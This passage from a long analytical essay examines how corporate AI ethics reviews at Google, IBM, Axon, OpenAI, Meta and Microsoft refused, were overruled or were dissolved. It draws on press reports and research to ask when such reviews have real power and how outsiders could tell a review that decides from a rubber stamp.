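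According to the fuller version of the Reuters report in Claims Journal, the committee had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on both of Google Cloud's ethics committees, and Frey's counterpart in sales were eager for a general ruling. Sales staff have good reason to want one, because a clear "no" saves them from working on deals that the committee will reject.

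According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the company had seen credit as a fairness problem since 2017. In 2019 a committee that reviews Google Cloud's products concluded that a creditworthiness product built with the data and technology of the time could disadvantage people by race or gender, which would conflict with Google's published principle against unfair bias. The committee confirmed this finding in mid-2020. A second committee, which reviews deals, then turned down "many" custom credit projects, and Google Cloud paused all such work.

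The two accounts differ on who decided. Reuters describes a unanimous vote by about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. Google describes four senior executives who must all agree, with disputes going to a higher level. Perhaps the larger group advised the four. If Google's description is right, the unanimous vote is less significant than it seems, because the committee could not have decided anything without unanimity.

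Weak business prospects are a poor explanation for the refusal, given the market Google expected, although a custom system for one client could still have been unattractive. Protest and bad publicity also seem unlikely reasons, since the project became public only a year later. Legal risk is harder to rule out, because US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and the harm that worried the committee could have led to a lawsuit. The long series of decisions makes it credible that the reviewers stopped the project, though perhaps partly out of legal caution.

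The pause was still in place in late 2021, but it covered only custom work. In *Taking care of business with Responsible AI*, Frey (2020) explains that Google Cloud has one review for its standard products and another for early-stage deals that involve building custom AI for a client. A lender can therefore build its own credit model with Google's standard tools. Quantiphi's *Enabling a Consumer Credit Agency to Deploy a Cloud-Based Credit Scoring Model* describes one that runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building models. According to FF News' *TransUnion Advances AI-Driven Credit Intelligence with Google Cloud*, the credit bureau TransUnion uses Google's Gemini models in software that turns plain-language requests into credit analyses.

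Neither example shows that Google broke its policy, because neither is clearly a scoring system that Google built for a client. But a biased score harms a borrower just as much when the lender built the scoring system alone.

### Faces and emotions at Google

In 2020, Google's most senior review body, the Advanced Technology Review Council, blocked new emotion features. The council has more than a dozen top executives and engineers. After its ruling, a Google Cloud committee blocked 13 emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, that the company had planned to add to a photo-analysis tool. The tool had labelled faces as joyful, sorrowful, angry or surprised since 2015, and in 2021 the committee was reviewing these four labels too. Frey and a colleague told Reuters that Google might soon replace them with a system that described movements, such as frowning, without interpreting them.

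Google seems to have kept the four old labels. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *偵測圖片中的臉孔和臉部特徵*, a guide to detecting faces in images, still showed developers how to retrieve scores for joy, anger, sorrow and surprise, and Google Cloud's list of features retired from the service doesn't include them. The council's objection that facial cues mean different things in different cultures applies to sorrow as much as to embarrassment. Google probably kept the old labels because customers were already using them. It could still have withdrawn them, since Microsoft announced in 2022 that existing customers would lose its own emotion features a year later.

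Google lost little by giving up the 13 blocked labels, and weak demand may have made the decision easier. Legal risk probably mattered less, since the EU had not yet proposed its restrictions on emotion recognition when Google's council ruled.

The same council had already narrowed another product in 2018, when it supported a Google Cloud proposal not to sell general-purpose facial recognition and told the team to look for narrower uses. This led to a celebrity recognition tool, which Google released only to approved media companies. Google shut it down in September 2025. Google gave no reason in its notice, but with so few permitted customers, the tool may not have earned enough to justify keeping it.

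Reviewers also narrowed Imagen, Google's image generator, before the public could use it. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that reviewers worried about faked pictures of real people, violence and pornography, so Google at first stopped the system from generating any people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried it were disappointed, especially because competitors' systems could generate people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could reliably spot the photorealistic ones. Google relaxed the rule to allow images of people whose faces were not photorealistic.

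Google withheld Imagen from the public, partly because the system tended to depict people with lighter skin and to match jobs with gender stereotypes. It began offering Imagen to cloud customers the following year, so the review delayed the product but didn't stop it. The team was right to test the software before relaxing the rule. But it ran the test because users wanted the feature, and nobody would have had the same motive to look for reasons to tighten the rule.

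### IBM and the fever cameras

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, an IBM board of about 20 department leaders refused to adapt facial recognition for a client that wanted to spot fevers and face coverings. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer and the board's co-chair, told Reuters that the board preferred manual checks partly because nobody would keep photos for an AI database.

This is the least documented of the Reuters cases, since it rests on Montgomery's account and doesn't identify the client or the contract's value. Reuters wrote that IBM announced its exit from facial recognition six months after the refusal. But IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced the exit to Congress in June 2020, and six months before that there was no pandemic, so the interval was probably much shorter. If IBM was already thinking of leaving the business, it gave up very little by turning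 down one custom project.

Legal risk could have led to the same outcome, because Illinois already let people sue companies that collected scans of their faces without consent. Bad publicity explains the general exit, which came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, better than it explains an earlier decision about a private request.

IBM later returned to facial recognition. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a system that matches fingerprints and, in later stages, faces. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reports that the plans included matching faces for immigration and law enforcement. IBM replied that it had given up only "general purpose" facial recognition, and that the new system could not take in video and was not for mass surveillance. Critics noted that the system compares one face with a whole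 database. In September 2020, IBM had called this the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance.

The contract doesn't contradict the board's decision about fever cameras, which have a different purpose and an easy manual alternative. But it does show how much a company can still do after promising to give up a "general purpose" technology. According to Biometric Update, the British system also covers passports and visas. IBM doesn't consider the system general purpose, despite this wide range of uses.

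### The drone contest

In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Software would turn a commander's spoken word, such as "left", into digital instructions for the drones. Google's proposal was among those selected, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, the company told the government it was withdrawing.

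Google dropped out of a Pentagon drone swarm contest after advancing, Bloomberg reported on 28 April in *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). According to records Bloomberg had seen, the decision followed an internal ethics review. UAS Vision's reprint of the report, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, adds that Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing" and that several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed. Later stages of the contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", which gave reviewers grounds to object.

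The records are better evidence than an interview with an ethics chief in one respect, because nobody at Google seems to have wanted them published. But they show only that the review came before the withdrawal, not that it caused the withdrawal. A Google spokesperson, who didn't answer questions about an ethics review, said the company had "decided not to pursue a bid" so it could concentrate on projects where its models work best. That wording is hard to reconcile with the fact that Google had already bid and been selected.

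Google may have been short of staff, since even a rich company has to decide where its engineers work. Organised protest is unlikely to have forced the decision, because the large staff letter against military work came more than two months later. Google may still have expected protests and headlines if word got out. It also had a reason to give the Pentagon a bland explanation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) describes Anthropic's tense negotiations at the time over limits on military use. They ended with the defence secretary ordering contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

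The ethics review probably contributed to the withdrawal, though it's impossible to say how much. The ethical answer was not obvious either, since Anthropic entered the same contest, and lost, after judging that its proposal did not cross its own limits on fully autonomous weapons.

"Resourcing" is a poor reason for Google to record, whether or not it was the real one, because the company's next defence team could read it as permission to bid again when more engineers are free.

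### The classified agreement that went ahead

In the week the withdrawal became public, news also broke that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, it also gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and requires Google to help change its safety settings when the government asks.

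Legal experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to follow the limits on surveillance and weapons. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms. Outsiders have seen only part of OpenAI's contract, so the comparison is uncertain.

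The drone review covered a single project with a stated use. Google's spokesperson likewise distinguished custom work from general access, saying that access to the company's models stops short of building custom ones for the Pentagon. Reviewers of a general agreement have no particular use to judge, because the customer chooses the uses later. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* points out that Google cannot see how its models are used on a classified network, and that lawful purposes could include the ones the drone contest was meant to serve. Similarly, in the lending case, Google examined the custom project closely, but customers could pursue a similar purpose with its general tools.

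It isn't publicly known whether an ethics review examined the classified agreement. Tom Lue, an executive at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, told staff in January that a "robust process" compared defence partnerships with the company's principles, according to a Claw Times report citing Business Insider. The main test was whether the benefits substantially exceeded the risks. Reviewers may therefore have considered and approved the agreement.

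A former DeepMind researcher gives a less reassuring account in Transformer. The researcher wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms and sent it to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees first reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied. The researcher learned of the deal late one night in a group chat. This is one side's account, but it suggests that a detailed objection reached the top of the company without anyone having to answer it.

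There is a reasonable case for Google's line, because a company that builds a system for commanding drones chooses that use itself, while one that sells a general model leaves the choice to the customer. Here the customer answers to an elected government, which has a better claim than Google's managers to decide how a country defends itself. TechSpot reports that Hassabis made a similar argument for supporting democratic governments, though for work on cybersecurity and biosecurity.

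The weakness of this defence is its reliance on the law to set the limits. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. The contract's main clause would therefore allow what its unenforceable clause discourages.

### Money and protest

Staff protest is a poor explanation for Google's two Pentagon decisions. The company went ahead with classified work even though more than 600 employees signed a letter against it. It withdrew the drone entry without any known protest against that project.

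Protest had worked in 2018, when Google let Project Maven, its contract for analysing drone footage, expire after about 4,000 employees signed a petition. But that contract was worth only a few million dollars, and Google has since become harder to pressure. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened staff throughout the industry. The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, and people have continued to leave. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over military work in October, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

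Money explains the two decisions better. Google gave up a chance at part of a $100 million prize, whereas classified agreements with the leading laboratories were worth up to $200 million each, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Refusing an agreement could also be dangerous. After Anthropic rejected the "any lawful purpose" terms, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, though a judge blocked enforcement of the label. Google would also have been refusing what its competitors accepted, since it was one of eight companies that the Pentagon named in classified-network agreements on 1 May, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

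This doesn't make the ethics review a pretence, since reviewers can have sincere objections and still win only when the company can afford to lose the business. Two decisions are too few to separate the effect of cost from the effect of having a specific weapon to object to.

### Outside the technology industry

There seems to be no comparable public account of a bank, insurer, retailer or manufacturer whose reviewers refused a named AI system. Axon's 2019 decision not to put facial recognition on its police body cameras comes close, but Axon is a technology supplier too. Hadley and colleagues heard about health and finance boards with the power to stop projects, but their study doesn't describe a particular refusal.

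The best available figure comes from a 2019 survey by the consultancy Capgemini, cited by Frey. Over 90% of the executives who responded had met ethical issues when adopting AI, and 40% of those abandoned the project completely. This suggests that companies in many industries stop projects for reasons that include ethics. But a company can abandon a project without a review body refusing it, and executives may exaggerate their scruples when describing their own conduct. Frey, a head of responsible AI, also presents the abandoned projects as lost benefits that better governance could save, rather than as successes.

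Refusals outside technology may be common but hard to see. A client knows when a software company turns down a sale, but a supplier may never learn that a hospital decided against a diagnostic tool partly for ethical reasons. Fewer reporters also ask companies outside technology about their AI committees. In the lending case, the financial firm was the one that wanted the system, and it could have asked another supplier.

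### Conditions the refusals share

The four main refusals have several features in common, though none has a complete record.

| Refusal | Customer or use | Stage | Written principle | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | A financial firm | Before a contract | Google's principle against unfair bias | Senior staff at Google Cloud |
| New emotion labels | 13 specific features, no single customer | Before release | None named | Google's top review council, then a Google Cloud committee |
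| Fever cameras | One client | At the client's request | None named | About 20 department leaders |
| Drone swarms | The Pentagon | After a successful bid, before the contest's later stages | Unclear, since Google had dropped its ban on weapons | Unknown |

The reviewers always had a specific use to consider, even when there was no single customer. This plausibly explains the refusals, because it is easier to identify who a biased loan decision would harm than who a general-purpose model would harm. The contrast with the classified agreement supports this explanation, but it is only one case.

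All four decisions also came early, when the company had little to lose by stopping, and none took away a product customers were already using. Reviewers can clearly refuse under those conditions, but these cases are poor evidence that they could do so when the company has more to lose.

A refusal probably lasts longer when senior reviewers make it, because a sales team has fewer people left to appeal to. But reporters are also more likely to hear about decisions made at the top, so refusals by junior reviewers may be missing from the record. The case for a written principle is weaker still, because reviewers can apparently object without one. Google left the drone contest a year after removing its published ban on weapons. A written principle may still make it easier to turn one refusal into a general policy, as happened with lending.

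Four cases can't show that any of these conditions causes refusals, because approved projects may have them too. If 90% of reviewed projects were at an early stage, four chosen at random would all be early about 66% of the time (0.9^4), even if the stage didn't affect the decision. If only half were early, this would happen about 6% of the time (0.5^4), and the pattern would be much stronger evidence that the stage matters. Companies don't publish the share of reviewed projects that are at an early stage. Google alone had completed thousands of reviews by 2022, according to its *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, and reporters learned the details of only a few.

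Some approved projects also met these conditions. Microsoft's synthetic voice service had a specific function, expert reviewers and the attention of the company's president before its full release, and Microsoft approved it with limits. A company that copies these conditions will give its reviewers a fair chance to refuse a project, but they may still approve it.

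## Reviews that were overruled, bypassed or dissolved

Management may override reviewers despite their clear objections, announce a product without consulting them, or close the body they sit on. Reviewers also sometimes approve systems they should have refused. Most known cases became public through resignations and leaks, so they probably overrepresent disputes in which somebody was angry enough to talk.

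### Axon's board and the Taser drone

The police supplier Axon set up an external ethics board in 2018 to advise it on new technology. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) says that Axon did not ask the board "to formally approve particular products". Each of the eleven members received $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each full meeting. They signed limited non-disclosure agreements, which let them question Axon's engineers about unreleased products and still criticise the company in public. Axon also accepted operating principles that committed it to involving the board at the earliest stages of new products, among other things.

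The arrangement worked at first. After a year of study, the board concluded in June 2019 that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras and asked Axon not to develop face-matching products. Axon agreed. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said in *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019), "Current face matching technology raises serious ethical concerns."

The board advised Axon to hold back at least until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races and genders. It put off the question of whether facial recognition on body cameras could ever be justified until the technology met those conditions. Axon had therefore accepted only a delay, and this weakness in the board's advice became important later.

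In 2022 Axon consulted the board about a drone armed with a Taser. The members voted eight to four against even a narrow pilot study, according to The Hill's *Company dropping plans to equip drones with tasers*. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Within days, Axon announced a much larger plan to place Taser drones in likely targets of mass shootings, including schools, and surround those places with live-streaming cameras.

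Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). The operating principles required that consultation. Nine members resigned within a week. Some accounts say the board had eleven members at the time, but The Markup reports twelve, which fits a vote of eight to four.

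The *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says that the members joined believing they could influence the company, and that for a time they did. They had always known they were only advisers, and Axon had rejected their advice before, but they would not accept its rush to announce a weapon they had just advised against testing. An advisory body can keep working after its advice is rejected, but it has little reason to continue if the company stops discussing decisions with it.

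In an interview reported in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith responded that the drone might save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. Smith rejected the members' charge that Axon was "trading on the tragedy" of recent shootings. This defense has some merit, since Axon had announced an idea rather than sold a weapon, and the public reaction helped to stop the project. Smith paused it within days and acknowledged that Axon had moved quickly after Uvalde. But the public debate would have been better if Axon had published the board's objections along with its own proposal.

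The pause came at almost the same time as the resignations and widespread public criticism, so it's hard to tell which did more to cause it. The members' resignations may have had more effect than their vote, but the following year Axon bought a maker of military drones.

Axon also returned to facial recognition. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Officers would not receive alerts during the trial, and staff would check the matches later. Smith described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Friedman objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny.

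Axon promised in 2019 to refrain from using facial recognition for the time being, so the trial does not clearly break that promise. The technology had become more accurate, as the board had required. But Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, so it was unclear whether the technology met the board's condition about equal performance. The board had also said that no place should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day the police announced the trial. Most of the board members who had set the conditions had left three years earlier, so they no longer had a formal role in judging whether Axon had met them.

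### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI set up a council of outside experts in October 2025. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that the members will advise the company and pose questions, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X, without warning the company's staff, that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults.

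In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its council of wellbeing advisors on its plan for an erotic "adult mode" in ChatGPT. The members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. Some users had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and one member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

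The age checks supported the council's second argument. OpenAI relied on software that estimates a user's age from behaviour, and at times it misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate around 12 million of them could have opened adult mode. Even a 1% error rate would have let in a million. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its software performed as well as others in the industry and that no such system is foolproof. This is a fair defence of the engineers' work but a poor one of the product, because if no age check is reliable, the company still has to decide whether adult mode is worth having when a large number of children will be using it.

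A perfect age check would also not have answered the first argument, because adults can become dependent on a chatbot too. OpenAI could reply that adults are entitled to take that risk, and many people would agree. The council's objection is strongest for users who are already isolated or suicidal, and an age check doesn't identify them.

Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, also raised concerns about adult mode and was dismissed soon afterwards, in January. OpenAI says the dismissal was over an allegation of discrimination and was unrelated to those concerns. Beiermeister calls the allegation "absolutely false", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will be able to safely relax*. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, colleagues with doubts about a product probably noticed the timing.

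OpenAI postponed the launch in early March, saying other work was a higher priority for more users. On 26 March it confirmed it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. It wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

By then OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, lists several:

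- Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, which they struggled to filter out.
- Some employees couldn't see how the feature served the company's mission of benefiting humanity.
- Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".
- OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

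OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, that week and was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Gus Hurwitz, a technology policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that the retreat from erotica should be seen first as "simply a pure business decision" (*What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means*, 2026).

The dates partly support Hurwitz. OpenAI continued with the project for about two months after hearing the council's unanimous objection, so the advice alone was not enough to stop it. But the council may have contributed indirectly to the decision to shelve the plan. The phrase "sexy suicide coach" appeared in the press between the March postponement and that decision, and it is unlikely to have reassured investors who were worried about the company's reputation. OpenAI's stated reason for waiting, the need for research on emotional attachment, also closely matches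 the council's first argument.

OpenAI delayed adult mode indefinitely, which is weaker than refusing it. In March the company still said it believed in "treating adults like adults", and it set no public test that adult mode would have to pass. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the plan still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's existing limits on erotica remained. If the decisive objections were about money and reputation, the plan could return when the lawsuits end or a competitor succeeds with the same feature, even if nobody has done the research.

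### Chatbot rules that Meta's reviewers approved

In August 2025, Reuters published details of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist, so giving these reviewers binding power would not have helped.

The document allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and to describe a child's attractiveness, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Another rule allowed them to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

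Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies and should never have been there. He admitted that enforcement had been uneven. Two weeks later, the company said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

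The review failed even if Stone's explanation is correct. If the examples contradicted Meta's policies, several departments approved a document without noticing that it permitted what the company prohibited. Otherwise, the reviewers read the examples and accepted them. The first possibility is more charitable to the individuals, but it should be just as worrying to a company that relies on such a review.

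Reuters did not explain how the approval happened, but the document's format suggests one possibility. It sorted sample answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones for the people who build and train the chatbots. Staff who work through hundreds of such examples have to decide exactly what to allow, and they may stop asking whether a chatbot should flirt with a child at all. Similarly, a team that spends weeks equalising the retailer's rejection rates may forget to ask whether the retailer should reject people based on a forecast.

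The number of departments that approved the document probably also mattered. A lawyer may assume that the ethicist has considered whether a rule is decent, while the ethicist assumes that the lawyer has checked the rules on children. Each signature makes the next reviewer feel safer about signing. A company can reduce this problem by having every reviewer write down which question they answered, so that it can spot unanswered questions before the launch.

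### Bard and the race with ChatGPT

Google's release of its chatbot Bard shows how an objection can weaken before it reaches the people who decide. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers treated its success as an emergency. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023.

Bloomberg reported the following month that employees who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar" and "worse than useless". One said its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another said its answers about scuba diving could get someone killed. Members of the company's responsible innovation team submitted a risk evaluation saying Bard was not ready. Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled them, according to Bloomberg. The New York Times reported that Gennai removed the recommendation against release from the document and played down the risks.

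Gennai disputed this account, telling the Times that the edits had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed further risks. Gennai told Bloomberg that no single person had made the decision, and that a group of senior managers from product, research and business had received the analysis and approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

According to Gennai, the review did have an effect. Google called Bard an experiment, opened it at first only to people in two countries who joined a waiting list, and warned them that it could be wrong. A head of review has to be able to correct colleagues' mistakes, but a recommendation not to launch isn't a factual error, and the senior managers needed to know that the people who had examined the product would have refused it. An evaluation that lists more risks can still be less of an obstacle to a launch if the recommendation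 against launching has been removed. The reviewers' text should reach the decision-makers unedited, with the team leader's disagreement attached.

Google had also begun to accept lower standards for some risks. Bloomberg reported that Gennai told colleagues in December 2022 that the company might have to compromise to release products faster. Of the categories in which Google scored products, child safety still required a perfect score, but 80 or 85% on fairness might now be enough for a launch. It's reasonable to treat some risks as more serious than others, and nobody knows how to score 100% on fairness. But the timing is troubling, because Google was discussing the compromise a few weeks after a competitor's launch, when nothing about fairness had changed.

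It is less clear whether the launch was wrong. People who used Bard could check its answers elsewhere, and ChatGPT was already giving millions of people unreliable advice. Google's managers may have judged that they would learn more from a cautious public trial than from further internal tests. If so, they could have signed an override giving that reason.

### Two bodies that companies closed

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on difficult questions about AI. The council was to meet four times that year, but Google closed it on 4 April, before it had met.

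Much of the protest was about Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to a member who ran a drone company. Another member resigned within days. Google said the council could not function as it had wanted "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

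The council hadn't criticised anything, so this wasn't a case of management silencing critics. Google had chosen the members itself without explaining its choices, and had given the council no stated power over products, so employees could judge it only by its membership. Google's defenders could say that a council on such questions ought to include conservatives, and that the protesters would have rejected any panel that did. This is a difficulty for a company that wants its advisers to reflect the public. A company that announces how it will choose members before it names them can at least have the argument about the procedure rather than the individuals.

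In March 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team helped product designers apply Microsoft's principles to products. It had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 had cut it to about seven.

Platformer had a recording of the meeting where John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, explained the reorganisation. He said the pressure from Microsoft's top executives to get OpenAI's latest models into customers' hands quickly was "very, very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he replied that the pressures remained the same.

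Microsoft replied that it still had its Office of Responsible AI and that, over six years, it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in its product teams. This is relevant because the ethics and society team did not decide Sensitive Use cases, and the formal reviews continued. Spreading the work among product teams can also make it more effective, since those teams write the software.

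But the team had been noticing problems while designers were still working, which a central office finds hard to do. Before Microsoft launched an image generator, team members warned in a memo that it could copy living artists' styles well enough to threaten their livelihoods, and suggested blocking those artists' names in requests. According to Platformer's sources, Microsoft had not done so when it began testing the tool with the public, though the company said it had changed the tool in response to the memo. A review committee depends on someone noticing such problems early. If the company keeps the committee but loses those people, fewer objections reach it, even though the written procedure has not changed.

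### What people who do the work report

These cases are too few and too selective to show why reviews lose, so it helps to look at research on ordinary practice. Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The interviewees described companies in which the published policy, the daily practice and the results had little to do with one another. They named three obstacles:

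- Companies organise work around product launches, so anything that might delay a launch has low priority.
- Companies reward teams for what they can measure, and a harm that never happened does not appear in any measurement.
- Frequent reorganisations break up the relationships that ethics staff rely on, since they usually have to persuade people they cannot command.

As a result, someone without formal authority who raises a concern to slow a launch risks their own reputation. The risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. This helps explain why few employees may object even when many have doubts.

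The obstacles that Ali and colleagues report match the cases well. Google hurried Bard's launch, and Microsoft reorganised its ethics team before abolishing it. But the interviews were with ethics workers, who remember the failed objections most clearly. A product manager might remember the same dispute as a vague worry raised two days before a launch. The interviews are good evidence of how the work feels and how it gets blocked, but much weaker evidence of how often the blocked objections were right.

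In more than 120 of the 161 studies from 2019 to 2025 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than building and releasing systems. Teams were short of staff, and product schedules left them little time for evaluation. Leaders often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a release. Some employees gave up this work and moved to projects with more resources, and others feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. Start-ups had even more trouble than large companies because they were fighting to survive.

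Deng and colleagues found that three-quarters of the studies mentioned the problem, but that share doesn't measure how badly companies treat the work. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, and most of the studies concerned older kinds of AI, so it's unclear how far the result applies to the laboratories that build the most capable models. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which gives them unusual knowledge of the subject but also a connection to one of the companies it concerns.

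### What wins support inside a company

Deng and colleagues also collected the arguments practitioners use to get support: the work can be made easier, it protects profit and reputation in the long run, customers want it, or the law requires it. The legal argument works especially well in companies that already have a strong compliance department. Managers who would treat an ethical concern as optional can see that breaking the law might shut them out of a market. Rules that haven't taken effect can also help, because companies start hiring and writing policies in advance.

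This fits what Hadley and colleagues heard in their interviews, where every board with decision power was in health or finance. It also suggests that the EU did harm beyond the delay itself when it postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, because an employee who was using the August 2026 deadline to get money for reviews would have lost a good argument.

The argument from profit is less dependable. It works when the ethical choice is also the profitable one, as it was for OpenAI by March 2026. But Google apparently went ahead with Project Nimbus on terms its own consultant had advised against. Reviewers who have spent years justifying their work as protection for the company's reputation will have trouble explaining why the company should refuse a harmful product that nobody outside will ever hear about.

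A company under legal pressure can satisfy the regulator and still make the same decisions as before, which is what Selbst feared would happen with impact assessments. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance. The legal scholar Lauren Edelman found the same pattern in how employers responded to US laws against workplace discrimination. The laws were vague, so employers created procedures, and courts came to accept those procedures as evidence of good faith even where the treatment of workers hadn't changed. Ari Waldman later described something similar in privacy law.

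Regulation can therefore give a review body staff and a budget without giving it any influence over a launch. Deng and colleagues recommend that laws require companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they identified. Under such a law, Google could still have released Bard against its reviewers' advice, but it would have had to explain why.

### Is competition to blame?

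Frimpong blames competition for "ethics suppression", which happens inside a company and may occur without any manager deciding to ignore the review. Frimpong distinguishes this from the more familiar charge of ethics washing, which means misleading outsiders about how much the company cares about ethics.

Besides hurried reviews and blocked objections, Frimpong blames divided responsibility. The decision is spread among legal, policy, engineering and product teams until nobody clearly owns it, which Frimpong considers the main problem at Google. At Meta, reviewers tended to respond to trouble after a release, although they could have intervened during development.

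The study is more useful as a list of things to check than as proof of a cause. Frimpong coded the documents alone and chose four companies that had both strong competitors and a documented dispute over ethics or governance, so every case was certain to show pressure and conflict together. Testing whether competition causes the conflict would also require companies with little competition, and competitive companies whose reviews remained effective. The evidence is weakest for Microsoft, where Frimpong found less visible conflict but still concluded that a well-developed review system was at risk.

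The Bard and Microsoft cases support the argument, since in both, managers talked openly about speed while a competitor or a partner was changing the market. The Axon case fits it badly, because Axon dominated the Taser market and no other company was about to put armed drones in schools. Smith was responding to a massacre and believed the drone could prevent the next one. This kind of urgency can arise without a competitor, and it may be harder to resist, because an executive who thinks lives are at stake will see a slow review as part of the danger.

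## How often reviews say no, and how to detect a rubber stamp

The refusals and overrides reported in the press are a small and unusual sample of review bodies' decisions. A review is a rubber stamp if it approves projects without any real chance of changing or stopping them. To find out whether a company's review is one, an outsider would want a full count of its decisions, but the published numbers are far from complete.

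Microsoft reported in 2026 that its Sensitive Uses team had processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the latest year. Its account of the programme doesn't include the number of refusals, or of projects that reviewers sent back or teams withdrew. The programme's section in the 2025 edition doesn't include these figures either. It describes a review that "culminates in requirements", often stricter than Microsoft's general rules. Microsoft released the products in both of the section's detailed examples, a voice feature for the Copilot assistant and a tool that drafts summaries of radiologists' findings.

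If a review normally ends in a list of requirements, a team that can't meet them may give up without anyone recording a refusal. Microsoft does turn business down, as it did with a Californian police department, so its unpublished number of refusals need not be zero. Google also publishes how many reviews it does but not their outcomes, and has said only that it refused "many" custom credit projects.

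Companies have some reason not to publish their refusal rates. Critics would call the review a rubber stamp if the rate were low, and sales staff would call it obstructive if the rate were high. Client confidentiality is a weaker excuse, because a company can publish a yearly total without naming any clients.

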